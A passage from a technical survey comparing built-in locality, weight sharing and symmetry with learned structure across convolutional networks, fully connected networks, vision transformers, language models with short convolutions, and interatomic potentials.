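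The experiment may understate the value of weight sharing because Neyshabur trained all the networks with data augmentation. If the augmentation shifts objects within the image, a locally connected network receives the same pattern at many positions and can learn similar filters at each. The experiment also has no network that shares weights without being local, so it measures only what sharing adds to locality.

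The number of weights does not by itself explain why convolutional networks outperform fully-connected ones on images. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at many widths and depths, and the convolutional networks had a clear advantage regardless of the number of weights.

If convolutional networks owe their advantage mainly to locality, rearranging the pixels should remove it. Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* by rearranging the pixels of all CIFAR-10 training and test images in the same way. Fully connected networks recognised objects as well as before. The deep convolutional network got worse as the scrambling became more thorough, until it was no better than fully connected networks with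 as many weights. On the original images, a convolutional network with about 6,000 weights had roughly matched fully connected networks with thousands of times as many.

The advantage also depends on the task. When Deza and colleagues trained networks to output the average colour of the same photographs, a shallow fully connected network made smaller errors than the deep convolutional one. Average colour is a weighted sum of all the pixels, so a fully connected layer can compute it exactly, and the task has no local structure for convolution to exploit.

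### Why training makes the difference

A wide enough fully connected network can represent any function that a convolutional network can, provided that its unneeded weights are zero and the weights that a convolution would share are equal. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) therefore looked at the combination of architecture and training algorithm to explain why convolutional networks need fewer training examples.

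Their proof concerns orthogonal-equivariant learning algorithms. An orthogonal matrix $R$ rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Rearranging the pixels of an image is one example, but most orthogonal matrices mix every pixel with every other. A learning algorithm is orthogonal-equivariant if applying the same $R$ to all training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Equivariance here is a property of the training procedure rather than of a network, as it was in the previous section.

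Gradient descent on a fully connected network has this property if the first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance. To see why, compare two training runs. The original run uses inputs $\mathbf{x}_i$ and starts from first-layer weights $\mathbf{W}$, and the rotated run uses inputs $R\mathbf{x}_i$ and starts from $\mathbf{W}R^\top$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix, $(\mathbf{W}R^\top)(R\mathbf{x}_i) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_i$, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers in both runs. Let $\boldsymbol\delta_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to those numbers. One step of gradient descent in the rotated run gives

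$$\mathbf{W}R^\top - \eta\sum_i \boldsymbol\delta_i (R\mathbf{x}_i)^\top = \left(\mathbf{W} - \eta\sum_i \boldsymbol\delta_i\mathbf{x}_i^\top\right)R^\top$$

The expression in the large brackets is the result of the same step in the original run. The first-layer weights therefore still differ only by the factor $R^\top$ after this step and every later one, so both runs end with the same predictions. Initial weights drawn from a Gaussian are as likely to be $\mathbf{W}R^\top$ as $\mathbf{W}$, so rotating the data doesn't change the distribution of the results. The argument also holds with weight decay and with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. It fails for a convolutional network because $\mathbf{W}R^\top$ generally lacks the zeros and repeated weights that the architecture requires.

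A small example from Li and colleagues shows that an algorithm that treats all rotations alike can need a lot of training data. Each input has $d$ entries, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the sign of that entry. An orthogonal-equivariant algorithm can use a new input only through its inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, there is at least a 50% chance that the new input's non-zero entry is in a position that none of them covered. All the inner products are then zero whichever label is correct, so the algorithm can only guess, and its overall error rate is at least 25%.

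In the main theorem, each input consists of $2d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the first $d$ or the last $d$ have the larger sum of squares. Any orthogonal-equivariant algorithm needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to get below a certain fixed error rate, however wide or deep the network. The number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs does not depend on $d$.

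The lower bound follows from the symmetry of the inputs. Rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so an algorithm that learns this rule must also learn every rotated version of it from the same number of examples. With $d=1$, the rule is the sign of $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Rotating by 45 degrees turns this expression into $2x_1x_2$, so the rule becomes whether the two numbers have the same sign. For larger $d$, the rotated rules include the sign of $\mathbf{a}^\top U\mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the two halves of the input and $U$ is any $d$-by-$d$ orthogonal matrix. Specifying $U$ takes $d(d-1)/2$ angles, so the number of clearly different rules grows exponentially with $d^2$. Each label supplies at most one bit of information about which rule is correct, so telling the rules apart takes on the order of $d^2$ labels.

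The convolutional network in the proof squares each number, sums the squares in each half, and combines the two totals. It has only four parameters to learn, whatever the size of $d$. This proves that a gap exists, but the task is very different from recognising photographs. The filter covers one number at a time, so the network makes no use of locality, and the designer has already matched the two pooling blocks to the two halves of the task. Li and colleagues also tested networks on images whose label indicated whether the first or second colour channel had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks with ten channels per hidden layer consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of hidden units, both on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

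The $d^2$ bound does not cover Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight based on the size of its recent gradients. Rotating the inputs changes those sizes, so the two runs above would diverge. But rearranging the inputs only rearranges the weights, so training with Adam is still permutation-equivariant. To study permutation-equivariant algorithms, Li and colleagues used a ring of $d$ black pixels with two white ones, which are adjacent in one texture and have one pixel between them in the other. Any such algorithm needs at least $d/10$ examples to tell the two textures apart with an expected error of 25%, which is 100 examples for a ring of 1,000 pixels. A two-layer convolutional network that fits nine examples will, with 99% probability, classify every ring correctly.

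### Tasks closer to vision

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, object that the sum-of-squares task is unlike classifying photographs. Its label depends on how two halves of the input interact, whereas the category of a photograph usually depends on a pattern, such as a cat, that can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background. In their own task, an image has $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$, and noise is added to the whole image. The label is the sign of the multiplier.

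Ignoring constants, logarithms and the noise level, a convolutional network needs at most $k+d$ examples. A locally connected network needs at least $kd$ and at most $k(k+d)$, and a fully connected one needs at least $k^2d$. The fully connected network must learn which inputs make up each patch and then learn the pattern separately in every patch, and each of these tasks multiplies the number of examples needed by $k$. Locality removes the need to find the patches, and weight sharing removes the need to relearn the pattern in each one. By these bounds, each constraint reduces the number of examples by a factor of at least about $kd/(k+d)$, so sharing is as valuable here as locality.

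Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied a task in which the label depends on a short run of bits at a fixed place in the input. For some such rules, gradient descent fails on a fully connected network of any practical size because the gradient is close to zero from the start. Weight sharing gives no benefit on this task, and their guarantee for convolutional networks also holds for locally connected ones. The value of sharing thus depends on how much the positions of the relevant patterns vary between inputs, which may be why Neyshabur found little benefit from it on images of house numbers.

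In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) derived exact learning curves for networks trained to imitate a convolutional network. The inputs have $P$ positions with a large number $D$ of features at each, and every training step uses a new example. If the positions are statistically independent, a locally connected network goes through the same sequence of errors as a convolutional one but takes exactly $P$ times as many steps, because each example contributes to the gradient of the shared filter once for every position but only once to each separate filter. Choosing the right filter size has a smaller effect, since a filter larger than the true one raises the number of examples needed from order $D$ to order $D\log D$.

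Pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and correlation can reduce the advantage of sharing. Suppose the labels contain noise and every pair of positions has correlation $c$. Each network then keeps some error even after long training, in proportion to the learning rate and the variance of the noise. If both networks use the same small learning rate, the ratio of their remaining errors is approximately

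$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{conv}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{local}}} = 1 + (P-1)\,c\,\sqrt{\frac{1+2T}{(1+T)^2 - T^2c^2}}$$

where $T$ is the mean square of the true filter's weights. With six positions, $T=1$ and $c=0.5$, the convolutional network's error is 3.2 times as large. An inaccuracy in its single filter has similar effects at correlated positions, and these add up instead of cancelling out. If each network has the learning rate that suits it best, the locally connected network does better in short training runs and the convolutional one in long runs. Mori and Weber assume Gaussian inputs and the same correlation between near and distant positions, so their formulas do not predict where the changeover would come for photographs.

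### Learning convolution from data

If a training method could find locality by itself, engineers would not need to build it in. Architecture searches rarely test whether this is possible, because they usually include convolution as a ready-made block. Some attention-based networks learn local connections, but only if they receive each pixel's position as an input.

Ordinary gradient descent does not turn a fully connected network into a convolutional one, even when the network starts out close to convolutional. Deza and colleagues set the first layer of a fully connected network to compute a convolution, which gave it 72,900 non-zero weights, and then added 4,105 random connections between other units. When they trained the network with all remaining weights held at zero, the total size of the added weights kept growing instead of shrinking. This was a preliminary experiment on one small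 network, but Neyshabur also found that gradient descent leaves the filters of a fully connected network dense, with similar weights for neighbouring pixels.

Neyshabur's alternative, β-LASSO, favours solutions with few non-zero weights. After computing the gradient, the program updates each weight $\theta$ in two stages:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} + \lambda\,\text{sign}(\theta)\right), \qquad \text{then}\quad \theta \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ if } |\theta| < \beta\lambda$$

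The term with $\lambda$ comes from a penalty on absolute values. It pushes large and small weights towards zero equally hard, unlike weight decay, which pushes small weights only weakly. The second stage removes any weight that has become small enough.

With this method, the shallow fully connected network reached 85.19% on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 epochs, up from 78.63% with ordinary training and close to the 85.86% of its locally connected counterpart. The penalty without the threshold gave 82.45%. The first-layer weights that survived were concentrated in small regions of the image, often with gaps between them, so the network developed locality even though the method contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. The deep convolutional network, which has the constraint built in, still scored higher, reaching 88.84% after a tenth as many epochs and starting with less than 1% as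 many weights.

People made several other choices in this experiment. Neyshabur fixed $\beta$ at 50, tried five values of $\lambda$ for each type of layer, and found that a stronger penalty on the layer corresponding to the convolution improved the result. The layer widths came from the convolutional network and also affected the result. With ordinary training, a fully connected network with the same depth and number of weights but a narrower first layer reached only 75.12%. Data augmentation also uses knowledge of the pixel layout, because shifting or rotating an image requires knowing which pixels are adjacent. β-LASSO does not learn weight sharing, which Neyshabur left for later work after proving a bound that suggests sharing helps only if the pattern of shared weights has a short description.

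Even so, a preference for few connections is much less specific than the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, and an engineer could try it on data whose structure nobody understands. In this case, people built less knowledge of images into the architecture, and the network learned most of what they left out, though this took more computation.

Pellegrini and Biroli obtained local connections by pruning a fully connected network, without data augmentation. They trained the network, which had three hidden layers, on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They removed the smallest 30% of the weights in each hidden layer, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again, repeating the cycle many times. Accuracy across the thousand categories rose from under 9% to over 12% when only about 1% of the weights remained. The first-layer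 units with the most surviving connections had compact filters for edges and patches of colour, with similar filters at different places in the image.

This result depends on having a lot of data. As Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the training set to as little as 2% of its original size, the gain from pruning disappeared and the surviving connections became scattered. The result also depends on the pruning rule. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) describes a network in which removing units that closely resembled others in their layer left a sparse, spatially organised structure. Other pruning methods did not produce comparable structure with the same number of weights. So the person who chooses what to remove still influences which structure emerges.

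Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, used neither a penalty nor pruning when they trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to distinguish two kinds of artificial texture, one of which varied more rapidly across the image. They made the textures by generating smooth Gaussian noise with the same statistics at every position, then passing each pixel through a function that flattens extreme values, which creates sharp edges. The network's accuracy exceeded 98%, and about half of its hidden units developed filters confined to a small region of the image. In related runs, such filters together covered the whole image and strongly resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

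As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt generated Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. The network was nearly as accurate on these images, but its filters were waves that extended across the whole image. In this task, pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to produce local filters, which require the more complex statistics that edges create.

Local filters are consistent with Li and colleagues' theorem. If someone rotated all the textures with an orthogonal matrix, the same training would produce rotated filters that were no longer local but predicted equally well. The network has to learn locality from the data, so it needs many examples. One of Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments used 100,000 training images per pixel, or 40 million images of 20 by 20 pixels. The human contribution here lies mainly in the data, because the researchers designed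 textures with edges and the same statistics everywhere.

Researchers now disagree about the source of locality in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many steps. A model that removed noise perfectly for its training set would only reproduce the training images, so something else must explain why real models produce new ones. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derived the best possible noise remover that is both local and equivariant to shifts. With its patch sizes matched to those of trained convolutional models, it accurately predicted the individual images that the models generated from given noise. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to models that generate discrete symbols. For one type, masked diffusion, the generation steps alone did not determine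 how the model generalises, even with locality and shift equivariance imposed.

Lukoianov and colleagues instead attribute the locality mainly to correlations in the training images. Their evidence, according to *Localized Diffusion Models* (2025), is that networks with different architectures all learn to remove noise locally. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) builds on their analysis with a simplified model in which the data are Gaussian and the noise remover is linear. In this model, the correlations determine which pixels influence which others, and the influence can reach far across the image.

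Both explanations can be right for photographs, since the built-in constraint and the correlations favour the same solution. Their predictions should differ for images with strong long-range correlations, where only an unconstrained network could use distant pixels. But correlations alone did not produce local filters in Ingrosso and Goldt's classifiers, so whether a network can learn locality from them seems to depend on its task.

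## Attention and image recognition without convolution

In a convolutional layer, the designer fixes which positions exchange information. A transformer instead works this out afresh for every input, using an operation called self-attention. Its input is a list of $N$ tokens, which are vectors standing for words, word fragments or pieces of an image. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$, each with $D$ numbers. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of all the values:

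$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{D}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp\left(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{D}\right)}$$

Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately.

Suppose one query has exponents of 0 and 1.1 for two tokens. The exponentials are about 1 and 3, so the weights are 25% and 75%. These weights depend only on what the tokens contain, so swapping the tokens gives the same average. More generally, if a matrix $P$ rearranges the tokens, the table of weights $A$ becomes $PAP^\top$ and the table of values $V$ becomes $PV$. The output is then $PAP^\top PV = PAV$, which is the old output in the new order. Self-attention by itself therefore treats its input as an unordered set, and each word gets the same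 output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". In a convolution, the weights depend on relative position and not on content. Both operations use the same learned parameters at every position.

### What designers add back

Designers add information about token order in several ways. The simplest is to add a learned vector for each position to the token at that position. These vectors start out random, so at first they carry no information about which positions are close together. Fixed sine and cosine vectors encode this from the start, because neighbouring positions get similar vectors. Llama and many other language models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so each attention score also depends on the distance between the tokens.

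Language models that generate text also have a causal mask, which sets $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever token $j$ comes after token $i$. This hard bias gives the model some information about order, since each output depends on which tokens came earlier. Tokenisers add an assumption before the network runs. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, count tokenisers as a form of locality because they merge characters that often occur side by side.

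Attention models for images usually add a step that divides the image into patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, then multiplies the 768 numbers in each square by the same matrix to produce a token. This first step is a convolution with large filters that do not overlap.

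A Vision Transformer's accuracy depends much more on its patches than on its position vectors. Nguyen and colleagues trained one with 86 million parameters on ImageNet and got 82.8% accuracy. Without position vectors it got 81.2%, so the network can recognise most photographs from an unordered collection of patches. They also shuffled the pixels in the same way in every image before cutting the patches. Accuracy fell to 57.6% when nearly all the pixels had moved. They suspect that shuffling also makes weight sharing less effective, because the shared matrix receives a different arrangement of pixels from each patch.

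Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that giving the model more information about image geometry did not improve its accuracy. On a test with five labelled images per category, accuracy was 64.0% when each patch had separate vectors for its row and column, and 64.2% when the patches were numbered in a single sequence.

### The Vision Transformer at three scales

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained each network on a large labelled collection (pretraining), then continued training it on the target task (fine-tuning). The table shows the percentage of ImageNet test images that their transformers classified correctly.

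| Pretraining images | 86 million parameters | 307 million | 632 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.91 | 76.53 | – |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 |
| 303 million (JFT-300M) | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 |

With the smallest collection, convolutional ResNets did better than the transformers, and larger transformers did worse than smaller ones. With the larger collections, the transformers did better than the ResNets. In a separate test on subsets of JFT-300M, a small transformer was much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both had 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. After some refinements to fine-tuning, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy, compared with 87.54% for a very large ResNet that had used four times as much computing time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

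The hybrid networks, which put a ResNet in front of the transformer, did better than plain transformers at lower pretraining compute, but this advantage disappeared as compute grew. One hybrid reached 84.9% accuracy with 106 exaFLOPs of pretraining (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), while a plain transformer reached 84.4% with 196. At about 1,600 exaFLOPs, a hybrid and a plain transformer both scored 87.12%.

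By then the plain transformers had learned some locality. Their position vectors were similar for nearby patches and reflected the rows and columns of the grid. Some heads in the early layers put most of their weight on small regions, which was less common in hybrids. At a much smaller scale, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021), in *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases*, trained networks of one to six blocks to fill in missing pixels using only CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks performed best and transformers clearly worst.

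### Single pixels and fully connected networks

Nguyen and colleagues also removed the patches, making every pixel a token and learning the position vectors from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a small transformer reached 83.7% accuracy with patches of two by two pixels and 86.4% with single pixels. On reduced ImageNet photographs, the largest models scored 75.6% with patches and 76.9% with pixels. The pixel version also generated slightly better images, but in that test another network had already compressed each image eightfold in height and width, so the tokens were not really pixels.

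These results show that a transformer can work without built-in locality, but not that locality hurt its performance, because the pixel networks also did far more computation. Replacing two-by-two patches with pixels gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs for attention to compare. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would have 65,536 times as many pairs as with ordinary patches. Nguyen and colleagues present the pixel transformer as a way to investigate locality, not as a practical method. The pixel transformer still shares weights, since the same matrices process every pixel.

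A fully connected network has neither locality nor weight sharing. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained such networks with layer normalisation and shortcut connections on 64 by 64 pixel images. They pretrained the networks on about 12 million ImageNet-21k images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
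| Fully connected, no pretraining or augmentation | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| Fully connected, augmentation only | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Fully connected, pretraining only | 69.9 | 43.0 | 15.2 |
| Fully connected, pretraining and augmentation | 91.5 | 76.4 | 38.7 |
| Twice as deep, predictions averaged over 100 crops | 95.5 | 82.6 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation only | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

The deeper network had 124 million parameters and also used pretraining and augmentation. One pass through the pretraining images took 450 seconds on a single graphics card, so all 800 passes would take about 100 hours.

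Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. It did on CIFAR-10, although the fully connected network needed 12 million extra images to outperform a small convolutional network trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. On ImageNet it was still 18 points behind, partly because it used lower-resolution images. Averaging over crops raised its ImageNet accuracy by 8 points, which suggests that it had trouble with off-centre objects.

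Data augmentation restored much of the missing bias. On CIFAR-10, training only on altered copies of the small dataset was more useful than pretraining on 12 million unaltered images. A person chose the alterations, which included flips and crops, knowing that they leave an image's category unchanged. Augmentation also made the network's first-layer filters more localised.

Adding a little convolution back can reduce accuracy if the method is crude. In *Interpolated-MLPs*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained a small fully connected network alongside a convolutional one, and after every epoch moved the fully connected network's weights towards the convolutional network's. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.4% without mixing and 62.1% when the convolutional weights completely replaced the others, but only 51.5% when they contributed 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the two networks were heading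 for different solutions. If so, accuracy fell because incompatible weights were averaged. A residual pathway prior avoids this by keeping the two paths separate.

### Why a weak bias calls for more examples

Engineers with a fixed amount of computing can spend it on more parameters $P$ or on more training examples $N$. For a fixed number of passes, the cost $C$ is proportional to $P \times N$. Bachmann and colleagues found that the best choices for their fully connected networks grew roughly as

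$$P^* \propto C^{0.35}, \qquad N^* \propto C^{0.65}$$

An earlier study of transformers trained on text found that the best number of parameters and the best number of training examples both grow roughly as the square root of the computing used. With 100 times as much computing, a transformer should therefore have about ten times as many parameters and train on about ten times as many examples. A fully connected network should have only about five times as many parameters but train on about twenty times as many examples.

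A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose the error has one part that falls with the number of parameters and another that falls with the number of examples:

$$E = aP^{-\alpha} + bN^{-\beta} + E_\infty$$

Substituting $N = C/P$, leaving out a constant factor, and minimising over $P$ gives

$$P^* \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad N^* \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is small, adding examples reduces the error slowly, so the second part soon dominates and most of the extra computing must go into examples. Bachmann and colleagues measured $\alpha \approx 1$ and $\beta \approx 0.35$. With these values the formula predicts exponents of 0.26 and 0.74, which are close enough to the fitted ones to support the explanation. Extra parameters cannot replace the locality and weight sharing that a fully connected network has to learn from examples.

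The comparison with transformers is less reliable because it is between image recognition and text. A fairer test would fit these exponents for different architectures on the same images.

### Convolutional networks with modern training

The Vision Transformer arrived with new training methods, so early comparisons with older networks often changed both the architecture and the training. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of training by applying the methods that had become usual for vision transformers to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. They used a different optimiser, stronger data augmentation and 300 epochs instead of 90. Accuracy rose to 78.8% with no change to the architecture.

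They then changed the design step by step to resemble Swin, a vision transformer that restricts attention to local windows. Making the network wider and having each spatial filter process a single channel added about a percentage point. Enlarging the filters from three by three to seven by seven added 0.7, and removing most of the non-linear functions added another 0.7. Using fewer normalisation layers brought the network to 81.4%, above the Swin model that required similar computation, without using attention. A few more changes brought the finished network, ConvNeXt, to 82.0%. Nearly half of the total gain came from the training recipe. The two families had also become more alike, since Swin restored the locality that was removed in the Vision Transformer, and ConvNeXt had wider filters than ResNet.

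That experiment used only ImageNet, where convolution should have an advantage. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images. Their largest network took 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips and reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, or 90.4% with one more form of augmentation. Published vision transformers had reached 90.2% and 90.3% in an estimated 120,000 and 130,000 hours, and another had reached 90.45% in about 280,000 hours.

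The transformer scores came from other papers, which had used a 3-billion-image version of the collection, and the NFNets were tuned for this particular chip. Small differences therefore mean little, but the results give no sign that convolution held the NFNets back. Smith and colleagues attribute the performance of any sensibly designed network mainly to its data and computing. On this evidence, the constraint stops mattering at large scale, which is a weaker claim than saying that training overcomes a handicap. The transformers in the 2020 experiments needed two to four times less computing than the ResNets, but this may be due more to the age of the ResNet design than to convolution itself.

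### Translation equivariance without the constraint

One might still expect convolutional networks to respond more consistently when an image shifts. To find out, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how fast a network's output changes under a very small shift:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \left.\frac{d}{dt}\right|_{t=0} T_{-t}\, f(T_t\, x)$$

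Here $T_t$ shifts an image by a distance $t$, and $T_{-t}$ shifts the output back if the output is also an image. A classifier outputs a list of scores, which needs no shift back. The derivative is zero for a perfectly equivariant network. Gruver and colleagues squared the derivative, divided by the number of outputs, and averaged over ImageNet test images.

They applied this measure to 410 trained classifiers. More accurate networks had smaller errors, but convolutional networks and vision transformers of similar accuracy did not differ significantly. Some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. The pattern was similar for rotations and for shifts of up to ten pixels.

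The explanation is aliasing, the effect that makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. A row of 16 pixels can represent waves of up to 8 cycles. If a layer produces a wave of 10 cycles, its samples look like those of a wave of −6 cycles. When the image moves one pixel to the right, this component appears to move 0.6 pixels to the left. Non-linear functions such as ReLU create sharp corners, which contain high frequencies, and layers that reduce the resolution lower the limit on the frequencies that can be represented. Both kinds of network contain these layers, which break the symmetry that convolution provides for shifts of less than a pixel.

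Training can reduce the error a good deal. Adding a filter to ResNet-50 that removes high frequencies before each reduction in resolution reduced it less than a better training recipe, a larger network or more data did elsewhere in the collection. Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. It misclassified 1.14% of them, while six networks designed to handle rotation misclassified between 0.68% and 2.28%.

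Learned equivariance is only approximate, and it weakened on unfamiliar data such as medical images, about as much in convolutional networks as in transformers. Gruver and colleagues still recommend exact constraints for problems such as molecules, where the symmetry is exact and the network may have to extrapolate.

### Short convolutions in language models

Locality has also returned to language models. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu starts from a simple recall task in which the model should predict B after the sequence A B … A. Attending from the second A to the first is not enough, because the causal mask keeps information about B from reaching the first A. The usual solution takes two layers. The first layer copies information from the first A to the position of B, and the second layer attends from the later A to that copy.

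Canon layers supply this copying directly. If $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the vector for token $t$, the layer computes

$$\mathbf{h}'_t = \mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{w}_0\odot\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{w}_1\odot\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{w}_2\odot\mathbf{h}_{t-2} + \mathbf{w}_3\odot\mathbf{h}_{t-3}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$. This is a convolution over four tokens. Allen-Zhu inserts it at up to four places in each block: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the fully connected part, and inside that part. The rest of the network keeps its global attention, so the layer makes local mixing easier without ruling anything out.

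Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers on artificial tasks with networks of under 100 million parameters. In one task, the input lists links between nodes, and the model has to name the node $k$ links after a given one without writing down intermediate steps. A transformer with rotary encoding, trained on up to eight links, was almost always wrong even at four. With Canon layers, it was right more than half the time at eight. The layers also raised transformers with no position encoding to about the level of those with rotary encoding. Even layers with fixed random weights gave large gains, which means that much of the benefit must come from the connections and not from what the layers learn.

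In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, the benefit of Canon layers was hard to detect because changing the random seed alone could move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) therefore reports 64 larger training runs. Sixteen compare Llama-style transformers with and without Canon layers, using the same data in the same order and the two best learning rates for each model. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, after training on a trillion tokens.

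| Parameters | Without Canon (%) | With Canon (%) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% |

The last column shows how much less text the Canon model needed to reach the other model's best final score. The worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run at every size on an average of 13 benchmarks. The Canon layers added at most 0.15% to the parameters and, in an optimised version, about 2 to 3% to the time per training step. However, the Canon models also applied rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the gains come from the two changes together.

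Unlike the Vision Transformer hybrids, these models show no sign of losing their advantage as they grow, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The advantage did shrink in models with gated linear attention, which replaces ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory. In those models, Canon layers saved 62% of the tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion, even though the models already had one short convolution.

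Some differences between architectures also persisted at scale. Models with fixed-size memories often matched or beat transformers on the standard benchmarks. But when Allen-Zhu asked models to find a birth year from a few statements interleaved with 500 unrelated tokens, those with fixed-size memories all did worse than transformers of the same size.

By November 2026, two much larger open language models also included short convolutions. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values, and Marin, with 535 billion, applies them to keys. Both also apply them to the outputs of the attention and fully connected parts. Other large open models, such as Falcon-H1 and Qwen3-Next, combine attention with layers that contain a short convolution and a fixed-size memory.

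## Rotational symmetry in models of molecules

Rotating a molecule in empty space leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the force on each atom with it. Gruver and colleagues recommended exact constraints for such problems. Researchers now disagree about whether these constraints are still worthwhile when data and computing are plentiful.

### The task and the ways to supply the symmetry

Density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate energies and forces for most collections of atoms, but it is too slow for large systems or long simulations. Researchers therefore train networks, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, to reproduce its results. The network receives the element and position $\mathbf{x}_i$ of every atom, and predicts the energy $E$ and the force $\mathbf{F}_i$ on each atom. For any rotation matrix $R$, the correct answers satisfy

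$$E(R\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,R\mathbf{x}_n) = E(\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n), \qquad \mathbf{F}_i(R\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,R\mathbf{x}_n) = R\,\mathbf{F}_i(\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n)$$

If the force on an atom points along the $x$ axis, rotating the molecule a quarter turn about the $z$ axis makes the force point along the $y$ axis.

The force on an atom is the negative derivative of the energy with respect to its position. A network that computes forces by differentiating a rotation-invariant energy therefore satisfies the second equation automatically. Many recent networks predict the forces directly instead. According to *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026), this makes them two to three times faster, but energy may drift during a simulation.

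Engineers can build the symmetry into the architecture in several ways. The simplest is to use only distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged. Another is to let each atom carry vectors, such as

$$\mathbf{v}_i = \sum_j \phi(d_{ij})\,(\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{x}_i)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two atoms and $\phi$ is a learned function. Rotating the molecule leaves every $\phi(d_{ij})$ alone and turns every difference, so $\mathbf{v}_i$ turns too. More elaborate networks also carry higher-order quantities, which describe finer angular detail. A quantity of order $\ell$ has $2\ell+1$ components, so order 0 is a single number and order 1 is a vector. Combining these quantities is expensive. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, put the cost of the plain method at the sixth power of the highest order, so doubling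 the order multiplies the cost by 64.

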